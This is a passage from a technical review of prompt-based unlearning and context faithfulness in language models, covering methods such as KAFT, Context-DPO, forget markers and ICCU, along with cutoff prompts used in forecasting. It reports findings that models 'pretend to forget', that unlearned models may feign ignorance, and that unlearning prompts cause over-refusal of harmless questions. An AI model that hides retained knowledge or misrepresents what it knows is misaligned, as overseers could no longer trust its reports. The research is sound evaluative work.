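The name-swapped and unanswerable examples also made each other more effective. When given a random passage, a single-answer model trained on unanswerable examples but not name-swapped ones abstained only 28 percent of the time. With both kinds of example in its training, it abstained 99 percent of the time.

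Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, used a similar mixture in a method called KAFT. They trained the model to give its own closed-book answer, instead of "unanswerable", when the passage was irrelevant or empty, and to label whether each answer came from the context. On conflict questions that all their models could answer from memory before fine-tuning, the largest KAFT model, with 540 billion weights, followed the passage 24 times as often as the same model after ordinary question-answering training.

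Ordinary training did so badly partly because its passages often lacked the answer, a problem that Longpre and colleagues had also found with T5. Li and colleagues estimated that 63 percent of the supposedly relevant passages in one trivia dataset did not support the answer the model had to give. After training on such data, a 62-billion-weight model followed counterfactual passages 15 percent of the time. Dropping the trivia dataset and filtering the others raised this to 52 percent, so cleaning up training data is a partial remedy even without counterfactual examples in training.

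For unlearning, the important difference between DisentQA and KAFT is how the model responds when the passage does not cover the question. If the prompt contains only the Lyon passage and a user asks where the French president lives, a KAFT model may treat the passage as irrelevant and answer "Paris" from memory, as it was trained to. A DisentQA model would probably say "unanswerable", which avoids revealing the original fact. But it would probably say the same when asked for the capital of Germany, a question the operator wanted it to keep answering.

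#### Preference training

Bi and colleagues gave the model pairs of responses to compare. In one example, the passage states that the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and that Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country. The reasoning in the faithful response leads to Komšić, and in the stubborn one to Charles III.

Their method, Context-DPO, applies a standard technique called direct preference optimisation to these pairs. Write y_w for the faithful response, y_l for the stubborn one and P_ref for the model before training. For each pair, training reduces

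−log σ( β [ log P_θ(y_w | x) / P_ref(y_w | x) − log P_θ(y_l | x) / P_ref(y_l | x) ] ),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model is held to its earlier behaviour. At the start both ratios are 1, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the faithful response and halves that of the stubborn one, the loss with β = 0.5 falls to about 0.41. The stubborn response therefore contributes directly to the training, whereas training only on correct answers never shows it to the model.

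The table gives the follow rate and then the retention rate on questions with one altered fact.

| Model | Before | Narrator prompt | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% / 25.6% | 77.3% / 13.3% | 92.3% / 3.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% / 44.3% | 32.7% / 30.3% | 69.7% / 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% / 40.5% | 60.3% / 20.0% | 78.6% / 11.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% / 43.3% | 58.0% / 20.3% | 74.3% / 11.6% |

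Training on the faithful responses alone raised the follow rate by less than 2 points on every model. This is hard to reconcile with the success of DisentQA and KAFT, which also trained only on correct answers, though with a wider mix of passages.

The training questions came from the same benchmark as these test questions, which may inflate the results. But the method also did well on name-swapped Natural Questions, where the share of Llama-3 replies containing the original answer fell from 69.5 to 8.5 percent. It did less well on questions that took two to four steps, with a false fact at each step. On these, the trained models followed the passage only about half the time and still gave the original answer in 12 to 21 percent of cases.

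#### Reinforcement learning

Newer methods let the model write its own answers and reward the ones that match the passage. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) makes its training questions from a database of simple facts. Some questions have a straightforward passage, some require reasoning and some include inconsistent text, and all three types also have counterfactual versions. *ReCon* (2026) covers passages that contradict one another or the model's memory, and uses a fixed rule to check each answer against the target. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trains on two different contexts for the same question, presumably so that a model can't get the reward with one fixed answer.

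*ReCon* and *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* both use an algorithm called GRPO. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives answer i an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where r_i is its reward. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Suppose the model answers the Lyon prompt eight times, with two answers of "Lyon" that earn 1 and six of "Paris" that earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each "Lyon" gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each "Paris" about −0.6.

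If all eight answers are "Paris", none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question. The best-remembered facts may therefore contribute least to the training, and the model has to learn to override them from other questions. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), an audit of reinforcement learning, preference training and supervised training, concludes that the gains come through mechanisms the model already had. This fits the evidence that networks contain components for copying from a passage. It gives no reason to think the training erases the remembered fact.

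### The price of obedience

A model that follows passages more closely also follows false ones more closely. Suppose passages contradict a model's memory on 100 questions. Either the passage or the memory is right each time, and the model always answers from one or the other. A remedy raises the rate at which it follows the passage from 80 to 95 percent. If the passage is right on 90 of the questions, correct answers rise from 74 to 86. If the passage is right on only 30, they fall from 38 to 32. The remedy helps only if the passages are right in more than half of the conflicts.

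Zhou and colleagues assumed that the passages were reliable. Lee and colleagues warn that users should check text from sources they do not control before applying the method. Bi and colleagues tested for side effects and found that scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, changed by about 1 point on average. But those questions came without passages, so the test can't show whether the trained models had become easier to mislead.

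One prompt in *FutureBench* (2026) instead tells the model that the context may be inaccurate and that it should prefer its own knowledge if the context seems wrong. This could protect a user from a planted falsehood, but it would undo an operator's attempt to hide a fact. Li and colleagues suggest training a model to rank several sources by trustworthiness, with its own memory somewhere in the middle. An operator's passage could then rank above memory and a user's passage below it, but they built only the version with a single passage and memory.

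Training can also teach a model to let any passage override its memory, even an irrelevant one. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, trained a small network on invented facts, then on questions that began with a false premise. They balanced the data between premises that affected the answer and premises that did not. The network soon handled the relevant premises well but kept doing badly on the irrelevant ones. It easily learned to ignore premises when all of them were irrelevant, so the difficulty lay in deciding when a premise should override its memory.

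Training on 160 examples gave better results with GPT-4o, whose accuracy on yes-or-no questions with a contradictory premise rose from about 50 percent, which is chance, to about 75 percent. GPT-4o also improved on irrelevant premises, but the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got worse on them. KAFT's good results with irrelevant passages don't show that the model's answers were right, because its test measured only whether the model had avoided copying from the passage.

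Prompting a model to abstain can also lower its accuracy on questions it could have answered. Zhou and colleagues gave models 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, with "I don't know" among the options and search results that did not always contain the answer. With the narrator prompt, an instruction and three examples, Llama-2-7B correctly abstained on 91.8 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 14.3 percent with the plain prompt. But its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88.7 to 43.5 percent. The much larger text-davinci-003 abstained almost as well and still got every answerable question right. A weaker model probably has low confidence even when the search results contain the answer, so encouraging it to abstain lowers its accuracy more.

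### Choosing a remedy

| Access | What to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A coherent passage, a strict instruction to use only that passage, and counterfactual examples. Use the narrator wording only if it helps on the model in question. | The reply may name both answers. |
| Scores for each token | The same prompt, plus context-aware decoding with a around 0.5. Contrast the passage and the instruction separately if the extra computing is affordable. | Correct answers may change when the passage is true or irrelevant. |
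| Weights | Preference training on faithful and stubborn responses, mixed with irrelevant passages and ordinary questions. | The model may obey false passages, or abstain too often. |

Tests that use only contradicting passages will miss most of the side effects of any of these remedies. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark that compares such techniques on 11 models, divides its CounterFact questions equally among correct, conflicting and irrelevant contexts. An operator hiding a fact could use the same division, but should count "Paris" as a failure after irrelevant passages as well as conflicting ones.

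## Methods of unlearning by prompt and their results on direct questions

Most published methods of unlearning by prompt attach false labels to examples, interfere with the question before the model reads it, or tell the model to withhold the answer. They do not supply a contradicting passage like the one about Lyon. Researchers have tested them mainly on questions that ask directly for the hidden information, such as "What is the capital of France?"

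### An instruction to forget

The simplest method puts an instruction before every question. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tried this with the seven Harry Potter novels. They told models to unlearn the series, to answer "as if you never knew about it", and not to tell anyone that they had unlearned anything. To follow these instructions, a model has to override everything it has stored about the books.

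The researchers used 300 questions about the novels from an earlier benchmark, and GPT-4 rated each reply's familiarity with the books from 0 to 5. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's score, and retraining the same model for 20 steps lowered it further. With only the instruction, Llama-2-13B scored lower than the retrained model, and GPT-4 scored lowest. The researchers conclude that the method works better as models get better at following instructions.

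GPT-4 got its low score by refusing to discuss Harry Potter. Refusing keeps the plot out of the reply but violates the rest of the instruction, because someone who had never heard of the books would have no reason to refuse.

A test on more models shows a less regular trend. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) told five open models not to give correct answers to questions on hazardous subjects. They measured the effect with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and checked for side effects with MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either test.

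| Model | Hazardous biology, before | With the instruction | MMLU, before | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.2% | 63.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Yi-34B | 76.2% | 43.0% | 72.8% | 61.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 71.6% | 46.4% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Mixtral-8x22B (141B) | 77.3% | 56.4% | 73.9% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 (236B) | 76.5% | 54.4% | 74.7% | 71.2% |

The smallest model hardly reacted to the instruction, as Thaker's explanation would predict, but the two largest withheld less than the two mid-sized ones. Yi-34B withheld more hazardous biology than any other model, and its score on ordinary exam questions also fell the most. The models may therefore differ both in how well they obey the instruction and in how broadly they apply it.

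The Harry Potter instruction also had a large side effect. It lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 0.577 to 0.189 on HellaSwag, an unrelated test in which a model picks the most likely of four endings for a description of an everyday scene. Retraining for 120 steps lowered it by only 0.02. Random guessing would score about 0.25, so the instruction seems to have made the model favor wrong endings. On easy school science questions, the instruction lowered accuracy from 0.744 to 0.639, and it made little difference on two other science tests. Thaker and colleagues suggest that such models are very sensitive to how a question is phrased, but they ran these tests only on Llama-2-7B, so the larger models may have lost less accuracy.

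#### Why the instruction failed on invented authors

The same approach failed on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. TOFU's creators trained Llama-2-7B on the full set, and the task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while remembering the rest. Adding an instruction to forget did not change the model's replies. Liu and colleagues also found that prompting produced very little forgetting on the two-author task.

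Thaker's team did not test why the two cases differ, so the following explanations are inference. A model learns about Harry Potter from many texts that describe the books in different words. It learned about the TOFU authors from 4,000 fixed question-and-answer pairs, and it usually repeated the trained answer word for word. This training could make the original answer so probable that no instruction overrides it. It could also make the model less likely to follow instructions, because none of the training questions came with an instruction to withhold the answer. The name "Harry Potter" also appears in many contexts in the model's training data, while the model learned the invented authors' names only from those pairs.

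Scoring can't be the main reason the results differ. A scale from 0 to 5 registers slightly vaguer replies that an exact match would miss, but here the replies stayed the same. It would be useful to train Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter questions in TOFU's format and then repeat the instruction. If the instruction failed, the form of training would be the cause. For now, a company that has trained a model on its own customer records should probably expect results closer to TOFU's.

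Thaker's team had more success when they only checked the model's replies. They blocked any reply that GPT-4 judged to contain information about the hidden authors. This stopped 92 to 98 percent of the replies about those authors and let through more than 99 percent of the correct replies about others. Llama-2-7B was a poor checker and, with ten authors to hide, blocked nearly everything, including 90 percent of the correct replies about other authors. A plain search for the hidden names blocked 92 to 100 percent of the replies about hidden authors and lost no correct replies about others, because nearly every TOFU question is about one named author.

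Hazardous questions gave a similar result. Telling a model to answer incorrectly if a question could help create a weapon cut its biology score from 63.7 to 48.7 percent, but also cut its MMLU score from 58.1 to 46.1. When a filter screened the questions first and the model was told to answer wrongly only on those the filter flagged, the biology score fell to 47.5 and the MMLU score only to 56.6. Recognising a question about a subject the model is supposed to hide is apparently easier than getting the model to disregard what it knows, and most of the stronger methods since then rely on this.

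### Demonstrations with changed labels

Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, set out to hide individual training examples. Suppose a company trains a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and one reviewer withdraws a glowing review. The prompt then has three parts:

1. the withdrawn review with the wrong label, "negative";
2. two to six other reviews with their correct labels;
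3. the review the model has to classify.

The wrong label is a small counterfactual passage that competes with the label the model learned for that text. Zhou and colleagues' counterfactual examples taught a general habit of following the passage, whereas the wrong label targets a single memory. The prompt should lower the model's confidence to that of a model that had never seen the glowing review, which would probably still call it positive but with less certainty. The correctly labelled reviews keep the confidence from falling too far.

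To find out whether it does, the researchers used a *membership test*, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. They trained ten models on different random portions of the data, so that some had seen a given review and others hadn't. They applied the prompt to the models that had seen it, recorded how confident these were in the correct label, and did the same without the prompt for the others. After fitting a bell curve to each group, they could compute, for any confidence s,

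Λ = p(s | trained on it, then unlearned) / p(s | never trained on it).

A high Λ suggests that the model was trained on the review. The tester sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1 percent of the cases in which the model was never trained on the review. If unlearning is perfect, the test will also flag only 1 percent of the cases in which the model was trained on it.

For ten withdrawn examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about passages, the prompt lowered the detection rate from 2.47 to 1.40 percent and accuracy on other questions from 72.2 to 60.3 percent. With five examples, detection fell from 2.41 to 1.83 percent and accuracy by about 3 points. These reductions in detection were large relative to the starting rates, but those rates were already low, and the larger reduction came with a larger drop in accuracy. On reviews and news articles, where the task was to assign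 a label, withdrawn examples were detected less often with the prompt than with a standard retraining method in 14 of 16 comparisons.

Variations on the prompt confirmed that the changed label matters. Leaving the correct label on the withdrawn review worked less well, and so did changing the label of another, randomly chosen review. With only two correctly labelled reviews, the model overcorrected.

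The method poses a privacy problem because the operator has to keep the withdrawn data and put it in the prompt, where an attacker might extract it. Pawelczyk and colleagues list prompt theft as an open problem, along with long forget lists and tasks that require free-form writing.

Wang and colleagues, who developed unlearning through a retrieval system, tested whether changed answers could hide a topic on open questions. For each of 100 Wikipedia topics, they put wrong answers to five questions into the prompt, then asked different questions about the same topic. The method hid the topic in only 5.8 percent of attempts on GPT-4o, 4.6 percent on Gemini and 13.8 percent on Llama-2-7B. These low rates are unsurprising, because a wrong answer to "Who wrote Harry Potter?" doesn't instruct a model to withhold the name of Harry's school. The result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because withdrawing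 one labelled example is a different task from hiding a whole topic.

### Retrieved entries with a confidentiality requirement

The retrieval method that Wang's team proposed hides whole topics. To make a model withhold Harry Potter, the operator prepares the database as follows:

1. Ask a language model to write a confidentiality requirement that forbids any content about Harry Potter, including characters, plots and places, and claims the highest priority.
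2. Check that the model to be controlled refuses a question when given this requirement, and rewrite the requirement if it doesn't.
3. Ask the model to describe Harry Potter from five different angles.
4. Attach the requirement to each description and store the five results as entries.

When a user asks about the books, the search system finds an entry because the description resembles the question. A template then combines the question and the entry with an instruction to respond based on that entry. If the search finds nothing, the model answers as usual.

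Unlike the Lyon passage, which supplies a false fact, the Harry Potter entry is true, so it creates no context-memory conflict about the books. The model instead has to choose between the user's request for an answer and the operator's order to withhold it. If it disobeys the order, it can recall the answer or copy it from the entry. Jin and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model could be strongly inclined to give the answer, since GPT-2 XL nearly always gave the original answer when a true sentence in the prompt stated it. Confidentiality entries therefore suit only models that reliably obey instructions.

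GPT-4o hid the topic in 99.2 percent of its replies, Gemini in 99.5 percent and Llama-2-7B in 99.8 percent, with GPT-4o judging all the replies. Rewording the questions lowered Llama's rate to 97.1 percent and hardly affected the others. Preparing five topics took about a minute, compared with 79 minutes for retraining.

These figures depend on whether the search finds the right entry. GPT-4o also did the searching, and it found the right entry every time. When the researchers switched to an open retrieval program with a DeepSeek model, the search found the right entry for 96.2 percent of questions and the method succeeded on 95.3 percent. Most of those failures therefore probably happened because the search missed the entry and the model answered normally.

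Wang's team also trained Llama-2-7B on 2,000 questions and answers, stored each training example with an instruction to keep it secret, and asked the model to complete the examples from their opening words. It withheld all of them. This complicates the explanation for TOFU, because here a model of the same kind obeyed an instruction about material it had just been trained on. The instruction may have worked because it came with the exact text it covered, because the long template made the prompt look unlike the training examples, or because the model had learned those examples less firmly.

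### Methods that add a trained part

An operator who runs the model can make unlearning depend less on the model obeying an instruction. Liu's team train a small separate classifier to recognise questions about the hidden subject. If it flags a question, the software changes the first number in each token's *embedding* (the vector that enters the model's first layer), for instance by adding random noise. The model then receives a corrupted version of the question.

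Too little noise would leave the fact recoverable, and too much might produce gibberish. So the researchers choose a target, such as the 25 percent accuracy of a guessing model, and let d(σ) be the distance between that target and the model's results at noise strength σ. They try values slightly above and below the current one and adjust it by

σ_new = σ − η [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ,

where μ is the size of the trial step and η controls how far to move. If more noise brings the results closer to the target, σ goes up. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, and the strength that the researchers found for Zephyr-7B also worked on much larger models.

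With damaged questions, the five models in the table above scored between 23.2 and 26.7 percent on hazardous biology in WMDP, and their MMLU scores did not change. On TOFU, the replies were statistically almost the same as those of a model that had never trained on the hidden authors. However, the researchers had trained the TOFU classifier on the test questions, so this result is little evidence of how the method handles new ones. The WMDP result is better evidence because they trained that classifier on made-up questions and kept the real ones for the test.

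With this method, the fact stays in the model's memory, but the damaged question no longer brings it out. The model has nothing to override, so context faithfulness hardly matters. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a later, related method that shifts the vectors between the model's layers instead and needs no training. In a comparison with 16 other methods on TOFU, it was the only one that suppressed the memorised answers in every Llama model tested without making the model collapse. Neither method works through an interface that accepts only text.

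#### Training a model to obey a forget marker

Takashiro and colleagues keep the forgetting in the prompt but train the model to respond to it. The operator puts the information to forget between two special markers, ahead of the question. If "Paris" is between the markers and the question is where the Eiffel Tower stands, the model should reply "forgot". If "Japan" is between them, it should reply "Paris". Training adjusts the weights to reduce

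L = − Σ log P_θ("forgot" | u, q) − Σ log P_θ(r | u, q),

where the first sum covers questions q that bear on the marked information u, and the second covers unrelated questions with their normal answers r. Qiu and colleagues still class this as an input-based method, because the weights need changing only once. After that, the operator can change what the model withholds by editing the prompt.

The researchers trained the model on questions about real authors and tested it on general knowledge. They compared their method with *few-shot prompting*, which gives an untrained model the rules and five examples. The table shows the share of relevant questions that the model answered with "forgot", then the share of unrelated questions that it answered correctly.

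| Model | Few-shot prompting | Trained markers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 95.7% / 6.8% | 92.3% / 42.7% |
| Llama2-13B | 96.6% / 1.7% | 89.7% / 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.4% / 36.8% | 46.2% / 74.4% |

With examples alone, the Llama models withheld almost everything relevant but answered hardly any unrelated questions. Training made them more selective, but the skill didn't fully generalize. When the training questions were about the lives of famous dead people, the three models answered "forgot" to only 14.5 to 32.5 percent of the relevant general-knowledge questions.

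The paper also reports a forgetting score of zero for a plain instruction and for changed labels, mostly because only the word "forgot" counted as success. The plain instruction didn't mention that word, and changed labels are meant to produce a different answer.

The team examined the trained models with the *logit lens*, which converts the vectors after each layer into word scores as if that layer were the last. With "Paris" between the markers and the question about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" appeared inside the network as the model processed the end of the prompt. "Forgot" became the highest-scoring word only in the final layer, at the last token. The researchers conclude that language models "pretend to forget".

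The summary statistic supports this less strongly than the example does. It counts the layers in which the correct answer ranks first. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B have 32 layers each, and the averages ranged from 0 to 0.42. If those averages follow the published formula, the correct answer did not rank first in any layer on most questions. It could still have been present in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect. The broader conclusion still holds, because the trained model is supposed to answer "Paris" again once the operator removes the markers.

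### Requests that accumulate

A prompt that lists every deletion request a company receives will eventually become too long as new requests arrive. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) addresses this by turning each batch of forget examples into a few readable rules. Software sorts the examples into clusters of similar meaning, and a language model writes one rule per cluster, such as a description of requests for making dangerous agents. The operator stores each rule with the cluster's centre, a vector c of length 1, and can then delete the examples. The operator adds rules for new requests and deletes a request's rules if it is withdrawn.

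When a question arrives, the software converts it into a vector e, also of length 1, and computes its distance from the nearest centre, 1 − e·c. If the distance is above a threshold, the model answers normally. Otherwise the software fetches the three nearest rules and has the model check whether the question matches any of them. If it does, the user gets a refusal. In a version that uses less compute, the model checks for a match and writes an ordinary answer in the same reply, and the software replaces the answer if there was a match. In that case the raw reply contains the answer the operator wants to hide, so the operator must not let anyone outside see it.

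In both versions the model only has to classify the question, and doesn't have to act ignorant. With Llama-3-8B, the results were as follows.

| Version | Hazardous biology questions refused | MMLU questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.8% | 3.1% |
| Distance check only | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Rules only | 97.8% | 27.4% |
| Filter adapted from Thaker and colleagues | 39.5% | 14.5% |

The distance check does most of the filtering, and the rules mainly keep the model from refusing harmless questions that lie near a cluster. Without the distance check, the rules made the model refuse more than a quarter of ordinary exam questions.

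The high refusal rates are partly a result of the setup, because Pan and Wang formed the clusters from the benchmark's own questions and set the threshold so that at least 95 percent of those questions would fall within it. Paraphrases and translations are a fairer test. On TOFU, the method refused 94 to 95 percent of paraphrased questions about hidden authors. On the two-author task in Russian, it refused all the questions, while a classifier trained on English questions refused 20 percent.

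The method also worked well as the list grew. After 20 batches of five authors each, the refusal rate for every earlier batch had changed by at most about 2 points, and wrongful refusals for other authors had risen from 2 to 5 percent. That rise is small, but a company with thousands of requests would have far more clusters that a harmless question could fall near.

### Refusals, professed ignorance and false answers

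Someone who asks for the capital of France may get a refusal, the reply "I don't know" or the wrong answer "Lyon". All three omit "Paris", but they give the user different information.

A user who gets a refusal can tell that the operator is hiding something. This does little harm when the subject is weapons or copyrighted novels, but with personal data it can itself be a leak, because anyone who tries enough names can work out who asked for deletion. Liu's team also point out that a model that had never seen the data would be very unlikely to reply with a stock refusal. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a model that never trained on the hidden TOFU authors still leaked on 23.75 percent of direct questions, compared with 98.25 percent for a model that had. Presumably some answers are easy to guess from the question, so a model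 that never gives a correct answer about those authors stands out. A refusal is also useless to a forecasting researcher, who needs a prediction.

How a refusal fails depends on what produces it. If the model is instructed to refuse, it may answer anyway, or mention the fact while explaining what it can't discuss. If separate software prints the refusal, it fails when the software doesn't recognise the question, and the user gets a full, normal answer.

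"I don't know" reveals less, provided that ignorance is plausible. It would be believable if the question were about an obscure novelist, but not if a model that can name the capital of Chad were asked for the capital of France. Takashiro's "forgot" reveals more, since it implies that the model once knew. Omissions can be revealing too. When Takashiro's team marked "Paris" as forgotten and asked for the three cities with the Colosseum, the Eiffel Tower and the Statue of Liberty, the model described only Rome and New York.

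Professed ignorance is also hard to verify. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) tested models whose weights researchers had altered, using multiple-choice questions whose fifth option was "I don't know". Models that had unlearned by gradient ascent, a common method, chose that option very often. But they still chose it at a high rate when the researchers replaced its text with something irrelevant, which means much of the apparent admission of ignorance was a preference for the fifth option. The same check would work for unlearning by prompt. A model that doesn't follow an instruction to profess ignorance will most likely give the original answer.

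A substitute answer such as "Lyon" looks like any other reply, so a user who can't check it has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. But the user is left with a false belief, and if the hidden fact is a private address, the substitute may be somebody else's address.

A substitute answer that changes each time can also reveal the original one. Suppose a model answers a four-option question by picking one of the three wrong options at random. If a user asks ten times, there is about a 95 percent chance that they will see all three wrong options and can identify the right one by elimination. An operator can avoid this by always supplying the same false answer.

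When a model doesn't fully follow the false passage, it may give both the original answer and the false one, as Llama-3 often did in tests by Bi and colleagues. Such a reply reveals the fact and shows the user that someone tried to replace it.

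## Indirect questions and step-by-step reasoning

A prompt that stops a model from naming the capital of France may not stop it from saying which city the French foreign ministry is in, which reveals the capital. An operator therefore has to suppress answers that reveal the fact indirectly, as well as the fact itself. Much of the evidence on whether prompts can do this comes from forecasting research, where a model has to behave as if it knew nothing about events after a chosen date.

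### Pretending that it is still 2018

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B on three sets of questions. One prompt told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and to assume it had never learned anything later. Another also banned it from reasoning about later events. Both prompts required the model to give the answer alone. The table gives an example from each set and the average success rate.

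| Questions | Example | Cutoff | Expected answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct facts (675) | Who is the US president? | 2022 | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Word meanings (303) | What does "TikTok" mean? | About 2010 | The ticking of a clock | 70.0% |
| Causal questions (689) | In which year were the Tokyo Olympics held? | 2018 | 2020 | 19.2% |

The Covid pandemic delayed the Tokyo Games to 2021. A model with no information from after 2018 would predict 2020, based on the usual four-year cycle. But the cutoff prompt seldom changed the models' answers to questions about events like this.

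When a question is direct, the answer is the fact to ignore, and the model can compare that fact's date with the cutoff. The Tokyo question doesn't mention the pandemic, so a model can go straight from "Tokyo Olympics" to "2021" without writing or recalling anything about the event it is supposed to ignore. The researchers suggest two further reasons for failures. Some training text carries no date, so a model may not know when a fact became true, and developers may not have trained these models to follow cutoff instructions.

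The scoring affects how much these percentages mean. For word meanings, software turned each definition into a vector and computed

s(o) = cos(o, old) / [cos(o, old) + cos(o, new)],

where o is the model's definition, "old" and "new" are the meanings before and after the cutoff, and cos measures how similar two vectors are. The study counted a success if the prompt raised s(o) by any amount. If similarity to the clock meaning rose from 0.30 to 0.35 while similarity to the video app stayed at 0.90, s(o) would rise from 25 to 28 percent. That counts as a success, although the model is still describing the app. Definitions that changed at random would succeed about half the time, so 70 percent is a modest result.

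For the other two sets, the prompt succeeded if it changed the model's choice of answer. This penalises a model that never learned the real outcome. If it answers 2020 both with and without the prompt, it has nothing to suppress but is still scored as a failure. The researchers dropped a question only if none of three other models could answer it, so GPT-4o probably faced some questions it could not answer.

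*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a closed-book check, keeping only the direct and causal questions that all its models answered correctly without a cutoff. With the same prompt, GPT-4o changed its answer on 56.7 percent of the causal questions, compared with 14.4 percent in the earlier study. Its success rate on direct questions was 64.7 percent, down from 85.5. The closed-book check doesn't obviously explain that drop, so other differences between the experiments probably matter too. Causal questions were still harder than direct ones for all three models tested, but by 8 to 17 percentage points instead of more than 60. Suppressed facts do still affect answers about their consequences, but the figure of 19.2 percent probably exaggerates how often.

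### Recalling before answering

As a remedy, Asai's team proposes having the model write one or two short sentences before it answers. In *self-recall*, the model states the cutoff. In *question-recall*, it states relevant facts and their years, or says that there are none. The researchers compared both with the instruction "Let's think step by step". For causal questions, the table shows how often each model chose the answer that fits the cutoff, a stricter measure than whether the answer changed.

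| Model | Cutoff prompt alone | With "step by step" | With self-recall | With self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

Self-recall accounts for most of the gain. On direct facts, the two sentences together raised Llama's success rate from 68.1 to 80.3 percent and GPT-4o's from 64.7 to 74.3, but gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse with them. Results on word meanings hardly changed.

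On the Tokyo question, a model might write that its knowledge ends in 2017 and that Tokyo won the right in 2013 to host the 2020 Games. The pandemic hasn't come up, so "2020" is the natural continuation. Open-ended reasoning gives the model room to write that the organisers postponed the Games, after which "2021" follows just as naturally. Asai's team offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis. It fits the tendency of models to repeat answers they have already stated. It also fits a result in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026), where models that continued from reasoning with an outdated conclusion repeated that conclusion in 65.6 to 87.0 percent of the cases where it conflicted with the evidence.

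The answer key sometimes differs from what a model without later knowledge would answer. One question is which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. With a 2010 cutoff, the key lists Morocco, the original host, instead of Equatorial Guinea, which replaced it. But African football's governing body didn't choose Morocco until January 2011. A model that knew nothing after 2009 would have to guess, so one that answers "Morocco" may be using knowledge from after the cutoff.

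Asai and colleagues also asked whether each of 900 wars, battles and other events from the 13th century onwards had ever occurred, using ten cutoffs per event, from the year it happened to nine years before. Llama-3.3-70B could date all 900 correctly. The plain prompt succeeded 67.3 percent of the time when the cutoff was the year of the event and 74.9 percent when it was nine years earlier, so a wider gap made the pretence somewhat easier. Averaged over all the cutoffs, the plain prompt scored 72.0 percent and the two recall sentences together scored 89.5 percent.

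The correct answer at all of these cutoffs was "No", so a model that answered "No" every time would have scored 100 percent. The test can't show whether the recall sentences made the model better at respecting the date or just more likely to say no. Asking about events from before the cutoff would settle this, and a forecasting researcher needs the model to remember those events anyway.

### Models trained to reason

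Developers train some newer models to write out long reasoning before every answer. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* found that these models did far better on causal questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 70 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the prompt, and OpenAI's o3 in 48 to 53 percent. DeepSeek-V3 did so in only 13 to 15 percent. R1 and V3 come from the same base model, so the difference must come mainly from later training. On direct facts the reasoning models had a small advantage at most, and GPT-4o did best on word meanings.

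R1 and o3 were trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and they often notice and correct their own mistakes as they do. GPT-4o had no such training and was only following an instruction, which may be why "Let's think step by step" harmed its performance. The instruction made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which reasons whether or not it is told to.

Even a high score here may not be enough for a forecasting researcher, because a fair test of foresight needs forecasts that do not depend on knowing the outcome. A reasoning model can answer the Tokyo question correctly by recalling the postponement, noting that it came after 2018 and working back to 2020, but that answer still depends on knowing about the later event.

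### Answering when the passage has no answer

Reasoning often made models less faithful on PFaithBench, a benchmark of 3,344 questions that *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* introduced in October 2026. It pairs each question with two versions of a passage, only one of which contains the answer. For example, one version of a passage about private schools mentions that compulsory education began in Massachusetts in 1852, and the other leaves out the state and the year. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if the passage is not enough.

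Alibaba's Qwen models let users switch the built-in reasoning, or "thinking", on and off. Of the 12 Qwen models tested in both modes, ten were more likely to answer with thinking on when the passage lacked the answer. Qwen3.6-27B answered in 56.6 percent of these cases with thinking on and 27.9 percent with it off. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception, answering in 17.3 percent with thinking on and 32.1 percent with it off. The prompt asked every model to explain its reasoning even with thinking off, so the experiment did not test the models without reasoning.

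Thinking did help Qwen3.6-27B when the passage contained the answer. The model wrongly answered "I don't know" in 2.1 percent of cases, down from 6.4 percent without thinking, and gave slightly more correct answers. With thinking, it was more likely to answer in general.

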